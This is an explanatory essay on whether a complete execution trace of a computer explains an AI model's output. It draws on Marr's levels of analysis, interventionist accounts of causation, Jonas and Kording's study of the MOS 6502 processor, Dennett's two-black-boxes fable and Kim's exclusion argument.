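# Does a Record of a Computer's Execution Explain What an AI Model Does?

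## What happens when a chip runs a model, and what it would take to explain the output

An execution trace is a complete record of every step a computer took in producing one output. Programmers use partial traces to find faults in ordinary software, where a person wrote each instruction for a reason. Current AI programs are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions whose behaviour depends on numbers called weights. An automatic training process, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them gradually until the outputs are good. Engineers can record a run of the finished network in as much detail as they like and still not understand how the network does its task. Philosophers of science, neuroscientists and AI researchers disagree about how much such a record would explain.

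*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) imagines that neuroscientists could record an animal's neural activity in any detail while it performed a task, and could alter that activity at will. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued that a great deal of work would still remain before neuroscientists could explain thought. This level of access is far from reality for brains, but researchers nearly have it for artificial networks, where only computing resources limit what they can observe or change.

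### From a prompt down to the transistors

A large language model is a network that continues text, such as "The capital of France is". Software splits the text into tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model processes and produces, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often several thousand long. The lists then pass through dozens of layers. Most of the computation in a layer is matrix multiplication, in which the computer multiplies a list x by a table of weights W to get a new list y. Each number in y is a sum of products: y_j = x_1·W_1j + x_2·W_2j + … Between multiplications, the computer applies simple functions, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and mixes in information from earlier tokens. One run from input to output is called a forward pass.

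Strictly speaking, the model returns only a probability for every token it could write next, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Surrounding software then chooses the token, either by taking the most likely one or by making a random draw weighted by the probabilities. "The output" can therefore mean the probabilities or the word "Paris". If the software used a weighted draw, explaining the probabilities does not fully explain why it chose that word.

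The chip runs a matrix multiplication as a kernel, a small program that cuts the matrices into blocks and spreads them over many processing units working at once. The kernel consists of machine instructions, such as loading numbers from memory, multiplying two of them, adding the product to a running total, and storing the total. The chip uses a fixed number of bits for each number, often sixteen, so it rounds as it goes. Logic gates carry out each instruction. These are small circuits that turn a few bits into another bit, and they are made of transistors, switches that pass or block a current depending on a voltage. At this level the computation consists of changing voltages, none of which is labeled as representing a concept such as "France".

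An engineer could record the trace at any of these depths. A model with 8 billion weights, which is small by current standards, uses each weight in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a single token takes about 16 billion operations. This figure is a rule of thumb, because some models leave part of their weights idle for a given token, and mixing in the earlier tokens adds operations. At one operation per second without a break, a person would need about 500 years to read the trace for one token and about 150,000 years for a 300-token answer.

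The transistor record is longer by many orders of magnitude. If a chip with 80 billion transistors takes five thousandths of a second to process the token, at 1.5 billion clock ticks a second, a list of every transistor's state at every tick has about 6 × 10^17 entries. Reading one entry per second would take about 19 billion years, which is longer than the universe has existed. A record this long can still be true, and a computer can search it even though no person could read it.

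A network small enough to trace on paper illustrates what the entries look like. Geiger and his co-authors describe one with thirteen numbers: four inputs (x1 to x4), two rows of four intermediate values, and one output. The first row holds max(0, x1 − x2), max(0, x2 − x1), max(0, x3 − x4) and max(0, x4 − x3), where max(0, n) replaces a negative n with zero. If the inputs are 1, 0, 1, 1, the first row is 1, 0, 0, 0 and the second is 1, 0, 1, 0. The output is a positive number, which stands for "no".

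That is a full trace of the arithmetic, but there is also a shorter description. The network checks whether the first two inputs match and whether the last two match, then outputs whether the two checks gave the same result. Here the first pair differs and the second matches, so the output is "no". Both descriptions are true of this run, but the shorter one also covers the other fifteen ways of setting four inputs to 0 or 1.

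### The case for the physical story

A complete physical record of a chip's voltages leaves no gaps, because each state of the chip follows from the state before it and any input from outside. Two observers with good enough instruments will write down the same record, whatever they believe about language or thought. The record also describes what happened in that chip on that occasion, whereas a claim about what the model "knows" about France describes, at best, a pattern that somebody has found in those events. These points give considerable support to the view that the voltages are the real explanation and that any higher-level description is commentary.

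The philosopher Elliott Sober defended a general version of this in 1999. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, Sober argued that lower-level detail never spoils an explanation, and that the worst one can say of it is that it "explains too much". He held that lower-level details produce what happens at higher levels, a claim that Daniel Dennett's thought experiment about two computers joined by a wire tests. He also contrasted illumination, which depends partly on the reader, with the completeness that physics is supposed to offer, which is "perfectly objective". On this view, if a reader finds 6 × 10^17 transistor states unhelpful, that reflects the reader and is not a flaw in the explanation.

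In 1972 the physiologist Horace Barlow proposed a dogma for neuroscience: describing what single nerve cells transmit to one another, and how they respond, is enough to understand how the nervous system functions. David Marr quotes the dogma in *The Philosophy and the Approach* (1982) and admits that he shared the excitement about it, but he gave it up after new discoveries stopped coming in the 1970s. Finding a cell that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother, he wrote, would tell us that the cell exists, but not why it exists or how anything could build one. His test for real understanding was whether we could program the process on a computer. If having a running program is enough to pass, neural networks suggest that the test is too easy, because the people who train them still have to investigate how they work.

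In everyday argument, the physical intuition usually appears at a higher level of description, as the claim that a language model is "just multiplying matrices". An essay on the forum LessWrong, *The algorithm isn’t doing X, it’s just doing Y*, gives the standard reply. At the physical level, a computer contains only particles, or strings of bits if we agree on a code. The same string can represent an integer, a letter, a date or part of a neural network, and nothing in the physical state determines which. Describing the computation as matrix multiplication already requires interpreting the voltages as numbers and arranging those numbers in tables. Anyone who objects to "it recognises dogs" because there are no dogs in the hardware should therefore also object to "it multiplies matrices". The essay does allow that it is "somewhat defensible" to say the machine is only changing voltages.

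This reply works against anyone who would describe the model only in terms of matrices, but it does much less to show which higher-level description is correct. The essay relies on the principle that if a machine for either of two tasks could do the other with little extra work, it makes no sense to ask which one it is "really" doing. One commenter replied that people once expected playing chess well to take general strategic thinking, but programs then mastered it with methods that were no use for anything else. We can know what a machine can be used for without knowing how it does it, and finding that out takes experiments on the machine.

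Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, call the sceptic's mistake the "re-description fallacy". Someone commits it by offering "it predicts the next token" or "it multiplies matrices" as an answer to a dispute about causal mechanisms. They add that even writing out the whole model as a single function would not, by itself, explain how the network behaves in a particular context. A model that translates well and an untrained one that prints gibberish both multiply matrices, so matrix multiplication can't explain the difference between them. A defender of the trace can reply that a trace also contains the particular numbers, which do differ between the two models. "It multiplies matrices" is therefore a much weaker explanation than a trace, and refuting it does not show that a trace fails to explain the output.

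### Levels of description

As an alternative to Barlow's dogma, Marr separated three levels of understanding a machine that processes information. His example is a supermarket cash register. The computational level covers what the machine does (here, addition) and why. The algorithmic level covers how it represents numbers and what procedure it follows, such as adding decimal digits from the right and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure. A child adding on paper may follow the same procedure as the register with entirely different parts. Two programmers once used Tinkertoys, a wooden construction set, to build a machine that plays unbeatable noughts and crosses by the standard method. Philosophers call it multiple realisation when different physical states or machines implement the same higher-level state or procedure.

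Marr explains why a cash register adds prices rather than multiplying them. His explanation starts from the rules a shop's bills should follow. Buying nothing should cost nothing. The order of the goods should not affect the bill, and neither should splitting them into two piles and paying for each. Returning an item should cancel its price. Together these rules define addition, so addition is the right operation for a shop. The wiring diagram shows that the register adds, which is useful for repairing it, but not why a shop needs it to add.

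Marr wrote that the levels are only loosely connected, and that some phenomena can be explained at only one or two of them, which need not include the top one. The afterimage that follows staring at a light bulb comes mainly from the eye's physical mechanisms. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations. The flipping presumably involves a brain circuit with two stable states, but few people would accept an explanation that left out the fact that the drawing has two equally good three-dimensional readings.

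Researchers applying the scheme to language models differ on what belongs at its lowest level, implementation. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, put the weights and artificial neurons there and leave out the chip. Ayonrinde and Jaburi put both the matrix multiplications and the hardware there. An older scheme with four levels, from Marr (1976), *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, is more useful here. It puts transistors and diodes at the lowest level, and adders, multipliers and memories at the one above.

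The physical level describes transistors, voltages and currents. The arithmetic level describes the numbers that the computer multiplies, adds and rounds. These levels are distinct because two chips can compute the same products with entirely different voltages. The algorithm level describes what the system represents and the procedure it applies to those representations. In the thirteen-number network, that means the two comparisons and the check between them. A feature is a property of the input or task that some pattern of activity stands for, such as "these two inputs match".

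### What an explanation has to do

We still need a way to decide which of these levels explains the output. Much recent work, including that of Geiger and colleagues, draws on the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that an explanation answers what-if questions. On his account, C causes E if some possible intervention on C would change E or its probability. An intervention sets C to a chosen value in a way that can affect E only through C. To explain why E had the value it had, we need the actual value of C and a rule E = f(C) that still holds under such interventions. We can then work out the value of E and what it would have been had C been different.

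The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the electric field around a long, straight, charged wire. The field's strength is λ/(2πrε₀), where λ is the charge per unit length, r the distance from the wire and ε₀ a constant of nature. Changing the charge, the distance or the shape of the wire changes the field, but repainting the wire does not. Charge and shape are difference-makers, factors whose change would have changed what is being explained. The wire's colour is not one, so it explains nothing about the field. The philosopher Wesley Salmon gives a well-known example of the same point, in which a man takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. It is true that men who take the pills do not become pregnant, and it follows that he won't, but he would not have become pregnant without the pills either. A trace of 16 billion operations may likewise include a great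 many steps that did occur but are irrelevant to why the word was "Paris".

Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake, however, have each objected that the what-if account always favours the lowest level, because a finer description lets us answer more what-if questions than a coarse one. The objection is serious, but it applies more to a physical theory of the chip than to a trace, which lists only what happened in one run. To learn what would have happened if something had been different, we need the weights and the rules of the machine, and then another run.

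The extra answers also need to be relevant to what we want to explain. In the encyclopedia's example of a broken window, we could use the full physics of the impact to work out how each shard would have flown after a slightly different throw. That would help explain why the window broke in exactly this pattern, but it is mostly irrelevant to why it broke at all.

Many questions are contrastive, meaning they have the form "why this rather than that?" Changing the second half can change the answer, even though the event stays the same. If we ask why the model wrote "Paris" rather than "Lyon", the answer presumably lies in whatever the network has stored about France and its capital. But it wrote "Paris" rather than an error message because the memory worked and the power stayed on. The same trace covers both explanations, without marking which entries are relevant to each.

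A single output, one answer on one occasion, also differs from a regularity, the pattern of answers over many inputs. Ku and his co-authors report an experiment in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, had to count the letters in a list. It was right 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, and 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29. They suggest this is because "30" appears more often in written text, and training a model to predict text makes it better at producing likely words than unlikely ones.

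A trace of GPT-4 miscounting one list of 29 letters would show, step by step, how it produced the wrong answer. But the suggested cause, word frequency, affected the model during training, and the trace starts after the weights are set. A defender of traces can fairly say that word frequencies shaped those weights and that traces from thousands of lists would contain the evidence, though somebody would still have to find the pattern in them.

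### Three questions in one

Asking whether a trace counts as an explanation combines three questions that can have different answers. One is whether the trace is true, which depends on whether the recording is complete and comes from the run in question.

Another question is whether a true trace explains anything. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that it does, in a thin sense. They call the trace the "straightforward explanation", which is available for every network and every input and amounts to a formal proof that this input gives this output, but they add that such explanations are usually neither concise nor illuminating. Philosophers of biology have a similar dispute about whether more relevant detail always makes an explanation better. Carl Craver rejects the claim that it does, though critics often attribute it to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal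 Approaches to Scientific Explanation*, he accepts that an "ideally complete" explanation would often be unwieldy and that scientists leave details out for legitimate practical reasons. That position still treats the complete account as the ideal, shortened only because of human limits, whereas his opponents think that leaving details out can make the explanation itself better.

The trace may still not explain the behaviour somebody asked about, which may be a contrast or a regularity that no single run contains. Those who look for a higher-level explanation disagree about whether there is a single correct one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network that handles new inputs well has one idealised explanation in terms of its own learned structure, which researchers can approximate more or less closely. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*,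 doubt that there is one true way to divide a network into parts. They think the best division depends on the aim, such as controlling the outputs or detecting deception, and they do not regard lower levels as more real than higher ones. If they are right, an algorithm-level explanation lacks the appeal of the physical record, which is the same for every observer.

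## A games processor recorded down to every transistor

The MOS 6502 processor went on sale in 1975, and it or a nearly identical version powered the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and the Atari Video Computer System, a games console. Engineers understand this processor at every level, and since 2010 they have had a simulation that gives the state of every transistor. It is therefore a good test of how much a physical record can explain, because anyone can check an explanation drawn from the record against the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017) ran that test in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, using the methods that neuroscientists use on brains.

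Their title echoes a 2002 essay by the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, *Can a biologist fix a radio?* Lazebnik imagined biologists who buy many identical radios, shoot them with metal particles at short range, and try to work out which damaged component caused which fault. For Lazebnik, understanding a radio means being able to repair a broken one. Jonas and Kording considered a radio too simple to compare with a nervous system, so they chose a processor.

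### From photographs to voltages

The wiring diagram came from the Visual6502 project. Its members dissolved the packaging of several chips in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope in 72 tiles, and traced the wires using software and hand labelling. They identified 3,510 transistors and every connection between them. They could not photograph one layer of the chip, so they inferred from the rest of the circuit another 1,018 transistors, which hold wires at a high voltage by default.

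The simulator built from the diagram calculates the voltage on every wire and produces about 1.5 gigabytes of data a second. Jonas and Kording treated three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours" and simulated ten seconds of each. The recordings show the games starting up without a player, because the simulator ran only 1,000 clock cycles a second and nobody had yet reconstructed the joystick hardware.

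### What an engineering student learns

The standard explanation of a processor begins with a cycle. The chip fetches an instruction from memory, and a circuit called the decoder turns the instruction into signals that switch other parts of the chip on or off. These parts include registers, which each hold one byte. If the instruction is to add, the signals connect the right registers to the arithmetic unit, which adds their contents. The result goes to memory or to a register, often the one called the accumulator, and the chip fetches the next instruction.

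The arithmetic unit contains a chain of one-bit adders. Each takes three inputs: a bit A from the first number, a bit B from the second, and a carry C from the column to its right. It outputs a sum bit, which is 1 if an odd number of the inputs are 1, and a new carry, which is 1 if at least two are. With A = 1, B = 1 and C = 0, the carry is 1 and the sum bit is 0, giving 10, which is two in binary. Eight adders in a row add two bytes. Each adder consists of logic gates, and each gate has a table giving its output for every combination of inputs.

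Most computer science students learn this account, and they can ignore individual transistors for much of it. They can use it to work out what the chip would do with different numbers in its registers, or with a program nobody has run before. Jonas and Kording used it as their example of a satisfying understanding and hoped the neuroscience methods would lead towards it.

### What the analyses found

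Jonas and Kording began with the wiring, using software they had developed earlier for brain connections. They sorted the transistors around three of the registers into groups according to what each one connects to. One group holds its state between clock ticks. Two others mostly act as inverters, which turn a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, and another controls when the registers exchange data with a shared set of wires. These are real roles, and this analysis probably came closer to the engineer's account than any of the others. But the method treats the groups as different types of transistor, like types of nerve cell, when the chip has only one physical type and the differences come from the surrounding circuit. They also had no method for getting from such groups to an adder.

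Next they damaged the chip, as neuroscientists do when they study the effects of brain lesions. They disabled each transistor in turn and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors changed nothing, and disabling any one of 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors were necessary for two of the games and 186 for only one. (These counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has, so one of them is presumably slightly off.)

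Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors carry out simple functions, such as adding, that are not specific to any game. A neuroscientist who got the same result from a brain might conclude that those parts were specific to *Donkey Kong*. Each result does correctly show that *Donkey Kong* would not have started with that transistor disabled. But the result depends on the instructions that the game happened to use while starting up, and Jonas and Kording think it is unlikely to hold for other games.

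Neuroscientists also study what a nerve cell responds to by plotting its activity against some property of what the animal sees. Jonas and Kording plotted how often each transistor switched on against the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn. A few transistors appeared to respond to particular brightnesses as clearly as cells in the visual system do. Jonas and Kording show five examples, and they know from the chip's design that none of the five is directly related to the brightness of the next pixel. The pattern probably arose because both the image on the screen and the chip's activity change from one stage of a game to another.

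Averaging the activity over patches of the chip produced signals much like brain recordings, with rhythms that varied by region. In a brain, researchers might take such rhythms as a clue to how regions communicate, but in the chip they are by-products of the computation. Among 64 transistors, most pairs had almost no correlation, yet a model that treated the transistors as independent was very poor at predicting how many would switch on together. Researchers have reported the same combination in nerve cells.

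Granger causality, a statistical method, did somewhat better. It tests whether adding the past of one signal, X, improves a prediction of another signal, Y, made from Y's own past. If it does, X "Granger-causes" Y. Applied to the averaged activity of five regions, the method correctly showed that the decoder affects the status bits, which record facts about recent results, and that the registers affect the accumulator. But it also showed communication between two parts of the decoder in *Donkey Kong* that work independently. In *Pitfall*, it missed the accumulator's effect on the registers. A reader who did not already know the chip could not tell which results were correct.

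The last analysis applied dimensionality reduction, which summarises many signals as combinations of a few underlying ones, to all 3,510 transistors at once. Jonas and Kording chose six underlying signals because that number gave the most interpretable results, and compared them with 25 signals whose purpose they already knew. Some of the six matched the two phases of the chip's clock, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The method had found signals that matter to the chip, but the researchers needed the known signals to recognise them. Knowing that a processor has a clock and uses memory also doesn't explain how it adds numbers.

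Jonas and Kording wanted a description of the chip's parts in which each part's output follows from its inputs and small parts combine into larger ones. They did not get one from any of this.

### Whether the transistors were enough

The study supports only the claim that these standard analyses of this record did not produce an explanation, not the broader conclusion that a complete physical record explains nothing. Jonas and Kording blame the approaches, and they think better theories would have helped. For example, researchers who already expected a processor to contain adders could have looked for them.

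Engineers routinely search for them. According to *Reverse Engineering the Fly Brain Using FlyCircuit Database* (2024), the electronics industry has long worked out what chips do from images of their insides, relying on experienced people to recognise the modules and how they relate. The trading firm Jane Street set a similar task as a public puzzle, *Can you reverse engineer an ASIC*. It supplies the layout of an unlabelled chip and some sample inputs and outputs, says that "everything the circuit does is in there," and asks readers to recover first the circuit and then its purpose.

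Engineers have also learned new things about the 6502 from its wiring diagram. Steil's 2010 talk *Reverse Engineering the MOS 6502 CPU* included new insights into the chip's "illegal" opcodes. These are instruction codes that the official documentation leaves undefined but that still make the chip do something. We can work out what they do from the transistors, but not from a student's account of the instruction cycle, which covers only what the designers intended. For this question, the lower level therefore gives the better explanation.

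Engineers can find an adder in the chip's wiring without consulting its designers. As far as the evidence goes, then, a defender of the physical story can fairly say that the explanation was in the record all along. But the engineers already have the concept of an adder when they look, and once they find one, they use the description of an adder, instead of the list of voltages, to predict what the chip will do next. The complete record was enough to test the idea that a circuit adds, but the analyses that started without that idea did not find it.

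### One chip, many programs

*Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall* all run on the same transistors with the same connections, so the wiring diagram does not explain why the screen shows a gorilla rather than a row of aliens. That depends on the program in memory. The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski raised this point against the study in Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain* (2016). He said that in the brain "the software is the hardware", whereas any number of programs can run on one processor.

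This is a problem for the comparison with brains, but it makes the comparison with AI closer. A data centre can run two language models one after the other on the same accelerator, a chip specialised for the arithmetic of neural networks. The transistors stay the same, and the models differ mainly in the weights loaded into memory. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026) draws the same parallel in its reconstruction of the Atari console, treating the contents of the game cartridge as if they were a network's weights.

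Their project also shows the reverse case, the same games on different machinery. They wrote two software versions of the console that work with instructions and registers but don't simulate the 6502's transistors. On all 64 games they tested, both versions matched the reference emulator in every byte of the console's working memory and every pixel on the screen. So a game can behave the same way without the original transistors, even though changing the cartridge changes the behaviour of a console whose transistors stay the same.

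The record of a run does contain some of the program. Every instruction travels from memory to the processor as voltages on eight wires, and someone who knew which wires to watch could write the instructions down. They would then be reading the program rather than the voltages. They would also get only the instructions that ran, so a recording of *Donkey Kong* starting up might not include the code for losing the last life. A trace of a language model would be more complete, because it would contain all the weights unless the model left some idle, but it would not explain what the weights do together.

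### Criticisms, and later attempts

Jonas presented the results at a workshop at MIT in 2015. He told Science News that some people in the audience said they had thought of the same idea years earlier, while others said he was taking the analogy too far and attacking a straw man. Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading", partly because brains have spare circuits that can take over when others fail. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador was more sympathetic and said it was unclear whether current methods would ever show how the brain computes.

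Jonas and Kording accept that brains differ from processors in many ways, but they argue that most of the differences should make the chip easier to understand. The chip is deterministic, and it has a few thousand parts of a single type, all accessible to experimenters. If a method fails on the chip, they see little reason to trust it on a brain.

Their experiments had limits, some of which they point out. The recordings were passive, since nobody could press a button and see what changed. Starting up three games uses only a small part of what the chip can do. They suggest that they would have learned more from removing transistors if they had also controlled the code, for instance by making the processor repeat a single arithmetic operation. They avoided such custom programs because neuroscientists have no equivalent for animals. That choice makes sense for a test of neuroscience, but it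 means the study did not use the best experiments available on a processor.

The removals were crude. Jonas and Kording disabled a transistor by forcing its input high, which leaves it permanently on rather than taking it out of the circuit. They also measured only whether the first frame appeared, so a chip with a faulty adder and one that never starts could both count as failures.

Benster, in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, argues that they left out the most informative kind of experiment, stimulating parts directly and observing the effects. An experimenter could vary the voltages on one transistor until its behaviour was clear, then study a handful together to learn how gates work, and then a small circuit such as an adder. Repeating this for every module and adding the wiring diagram might give the layered description that engineers want. This would probably work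 on the 6502 because its simulator allows any manipulation, though deciding which transistors belong together would be hard. Benster acknowledges the same difficulty for brains, whose modules are unknown and may not form a hierarchy.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, looked more closely at removing parts one at a time. They used a very small network that had learned to play *Space Invaders*, though not well. It averaged 337 points, compared with 148 for random moves and 1,652 for a human. Removing neuron 0 made little difference to the score, but cutting only that neuron's connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. These results seem contradictory because removing the neuron also removes that connection.

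To resolve this, they removed parts in combination. They put the parts in a random order, removed a group of them, and measured how much the score changed when a further part, i, went too. The average of this difference over many orders is the part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory for dividing a joint result fairly:

φ_i = average of [score with group S and i working − score with only S working]

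By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important in the network, mainly because of its connection to itself. A different connection into neuron 0 was harmful. Removing the whole neuron may have had so little effect because it removed both the benefit and the harm.

Removing parts in combination therefore corrects some mistakes that come from removing them one at a time, but it requires many more tests. The 6502 has about 6.2 million pairs of transistors, and far more groups of three. The results also rank the parts by importance but don't show what each part does. Fakhar and Hilgetag had to examine the network's mechanism separately to find that out.

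The Atari reconstruction by Maier and colleagues brings a newer family of methods to the same kind of machine. Many techniques for explaining neural networks use gradients, which measure how much an output would change if an input changed very slightly. On an ordinary processor this does not work, because a bit is either 0 or 1 and has no slight changes. Their solution is to pair each exact ("hard") operation with a smooth ("soft") approximation, and to calculate

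soft + stop(hard − soft)

When the program runs forwards, the two soft terms cancel and leave the exact value. When it calculates gradients, "stop" makes it treat the bracket as a constant, so only the smooth version contributes to them. The game runs exactly as before, and the gradients are a useful substitute for ones that do not exist.

They tried this on *Space Invaders*, where the joystick moves a cannon along the bottom of the screen. The simplest gradient was exactly zero, which would suggest that the joystick has no effect on the picture. This happened because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number of columns, which can't change by a tiny amount. After they added a smooth version of the position, the gradient showed that pushing right affected only the cannon. Working backwards from the cannon's movement, the method correctly gave equal and opposite values for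 right and left, and zero for up and down.

This is a better result than any in the 2017 study, but it answers an easier question. Maier and his co-authors knew the machine's design, so they knew the gradient got lost at the position and could repair it there. They say they have built a testing ground but have not yet used it to compare methods of explanation. Its main value for now may be the false zero, since on a trained network nobody would have had the wiring to check it against.

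AI has begun to help security researchers analyze processors whose design they do not know. Aznarez and Borgogno (2026), in *No Spec, No Problem*, describe a partly automated process that recovered an undocumented processor's instruction set, a task that has traditionally taken months by hand. The instruction set let them read the device's software and look for flaws. This work required a description of the processor at the level of its instructions, well above its transistors.

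A more basic objection is that a processor is a different kind of system from a brain or a neural network. *Can a Neuroscientist Understand an LLM?*, an essay by a neuroscientist, argues that engineers deliberately isolate each layer of a computer from the others. People who design transistors need not think about video games, and a game's programmer need not think about transistors, so we should expect to find little by matching transistors to what is on the screen. Brains and neural networks develop through gradual changes to the whole system that improve its performance, and this seems to tie their internal parts more closely to the outside world. The essay points out that researchers using neuroscience-style methods have found far more in language models than in the 6502, including internal activity they can adjust to steer the output predictably.

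The essay offers its explanation for this as a guess, but the difference in results is real, and it limits what we can learn about AI from the 6502. A running language model has both kinds of structure. The accelerator consists of engineered layers, like the 6502, and its designers did not know which models it would run. Searching its transistors for one that responds to France would probably be as uninformative as searching the 6502 for the *Donkey Kong* transistor. But training shaped the weights as a whole, and the numbers they produce during a forward pass are a much more promising place to look.

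## Dennett's two computers joined by a wire, and whether only physical causes do any work

Engineers who know what an adder looks like can find one in a wiring diagram. *Two Black Boxes* (Dennett, 2010) describes a pair of machines whose behaviour depends on something much harder to find in the hardware. The fable comes from Daniel Dennett's 1995 book *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and began as an impromptu response to a talk the philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave at Harvard in November 1990. Kim is best known for arguing that higher-level properties, such as beliefs, cause nothing unless they are physical properties.

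### Red, green and amber strings

A long copper wire joins two black boxes. Box A has two buttons, a and b, and box B has a red, a green and an amber light. Pressing a makes the red light flash, and pressing b makes the green light flash. Scientists run a few billion trials under many conditions without finding an exception, and they never see the amber light flash. Cutting the wire stops the effect. They expect to find a simple signal in the wire, perhaps a low voltage for a and a high voltage for b.

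Instead, each press sends 10,000 bits down the wire, in a different pattern every time. Box B contains an ordinary supercomputer with a huge program and a huge database. An incoming string sets off a few billion operations, which end in a 1 for the red light or a 0 for the green one. The scientists can explain every step. If they send the same string again, they get the same colour, but almost never through the same intermediate states, because the program keeps a copy of each input and its memory has therefore changed slightly.

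Next the scientists disconnect box A and send strings of their own. A copy of a red string still turns on the red light, but if they change even one bit, the amber light nearly always comes on. Almost all random strings turn on the amber light too. The scientists can only find out a new string's colour by running it through box B or working through the program by hand. Some theorists call the colours "emergent", meaning that nobody could predict them from the bits even in principle. Dennett thinks this unlikely, because each case is as predictable as any other run of a deterministic program.

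Box A contains another supercomputer, of a different make and running a different program. When somebody presses a button, the program reads an internal clock and uses the time to decide which routines to run and in what order. That explains why the strings practically never repeat, but not why the strings sent after somebody presses button a turn on the red light. The scientists also discover that about one press in a billion gives the wrong colour.

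Finally Al and Bo, the programmers who built the boxes, explain how they work. Each had spent years on an expert system, a program that stores facts and deduces more facts from them. Button a makes box A choose one of its facts at random, translate it into English and send it in ASCII, a standard code that gives each letter a pattern of bits. Button b makes it send a falsehood. Box B translates the sentence into its own format and checks it against its database. The light is red if the sentence comes out true, green if false, and amber if the string is not a well-formed English sentence. After this explanation, anyone can write a string that turns the light red by coding "Whales don't fly" in ASCII, or one that turns it green by coding "New York is the capital of Spain".

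### What the traces left out

Before Al and Bo arrived, the scientists could fully explain the causes of any single flash. They did not know what the strings that produced red flashes had in common, and they could not say what a new string would do. A trace records one run, so it does not show which colour an unsent string would produce. Running the program would show this, but only for one string at a time, and each string would take a few billion operations. There are about 2 × 10^3010 possible strings of 10,000 bits, so nobody could make a table of them.

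Comparing the strings bit by bit would not have helped much either. In ASCII, the capital letters B and C are 1000010 and 1000011, so flipping one bit changes "Bats have wings" to "Cats have wings", and the light turns green instead of red. "Whales don't fly" has a very different bit pattern from "Bats have wings", yet both turn the light red. Most flips produce misspellings such as "Whales don't gly", which is why tampering usually turns the light amber.

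The builders' explanation probably covers the one-in-a-billion exceptions as well. Al and Bo filled their databases separately, with roughly the same facts, so box A will occasionally send a sentence that is true according to its own database but false according to box B's. The trace of such a run would look normal.

It also corrects the scientists' conclusion that a string never changes colour. Philosophers in the fable write a sentence stating that box B has received that same sentence fewer than 101 times. The string is red the first hundred times and green afterwards. Anyone who knows that box B checks sentences for truth can predict this, whereas the traces of ordinary strings gave no reason to expect it.

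Dennett stipulates that brilliant and expensive research failed, but this is unrealistic. Real investigators would almost certainly have tried reading the bits as ASCII, and anyone who took box B's program apart would have found the part that handles English grammar, much as engineers find an adder. The fable is therefore weak evidence about how often people with complete records miss the explanation, but it does show that somebody could understand every step of every run and still miss it.

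### Objections inside the fable

Some of the philosophers in the fable object that the red light does not quite mean "true in English". Some English truths take millions of bits to write down, and some of the "facts" in the databases have since turned out to be wrong. A better definition might be a fairly short English sentence that box B "believes" to be true. Critics find counterexamples to this too, and Al and Bo reply that nobody has a better description. Box B's database exists independently of its lights, and anyone can look up what is in it, so a prediction based on the database could turn out wrong. The revised definition is therefore not empty, as it would be if "believes" meant only "flashes red at".

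Others say that the link between button a and the red light is a reliable pattern but not a causal one. Their opponents compare pressing the button to turning the key in a car. If the wire had carried a low voltage for one button and a high voltage for the other, everyone would have accepted that pressing the button causes the light to flash. The actual machinery is far more roundabout, but the scientists can trace the causal path in every case, so it is hard to see why the extra complexity should make the link less causal.

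A different group accepts the causal link but denies that it has anything to do with meaning. They think red is really a very complicated syntactic property, a property of the pattern of symbols regardless of what they mean. They don't specify the property or explain how young children can produce examples of it so easily. Al and Bo ask what the philosophers would have said if they had found them hiding inside the boxes, following the same scheme by hand. Presumably the philosophers would have agreed that the cause was truth, or what Bo took to be true. Some reply that Al and Bo were in the boxes in a sense, since they had modelled the databases on their own beliefs. Others conclude that there is no meaning anywhere, even in people.

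In a postscript, Dennett accepts that some "utterly inscrutable" syntactic property picks out the red strings. But he thinks only the language of meaning can specify it in a "compact, generative, explanatory way", where generative means that we can use the description to produce new examples. He also thinks replacing box B with Bo would make no important difference, because Bo's brain is also a physical system, and some equally inscrutable property would capture which strings Bo answers with the red light. He sees the same problem in cases that don't involve meaning, since it would be just as hard to list the physical properties shared by every sound that people hear as an English "r", or by everything red.

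In this postscript, Dennett concedes that a physical description of the red strings exists. The dispute is over whether that description is useful as an explanation. Someone could agree with Dennett about that and still insist that only the electricity causes anything.

### Kim's exclusion argument

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* (2003), philosophers used to ask how an immaterial soul could move a body. Most no longer believe in souls, and they now ask how mental properties could be causally relevant to what a body does. Kim's argument is a challenge to anyone who thinks that mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. It has roughly these premises:

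1. Whenever something has a higher-level property M, it also has some physical property P that is enough to give it M.
2. M and P are different properties, because something could have M by way of another physical property.
3. Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, meaning one that is enough to bring it about.
4. If an event has a sufficient cause, nothing distinct from that cause also causes it at the same time, except in cases like that of two marksmen who each fire a fatal shot at once.
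5. Higher-level properties and physical ones do not routinely double up like the two marksmen.

It follows that M does not cause the event. Anyone who accepts the other premises but still holds that M is a cause has to reject the second premise and say that M is identical to P.

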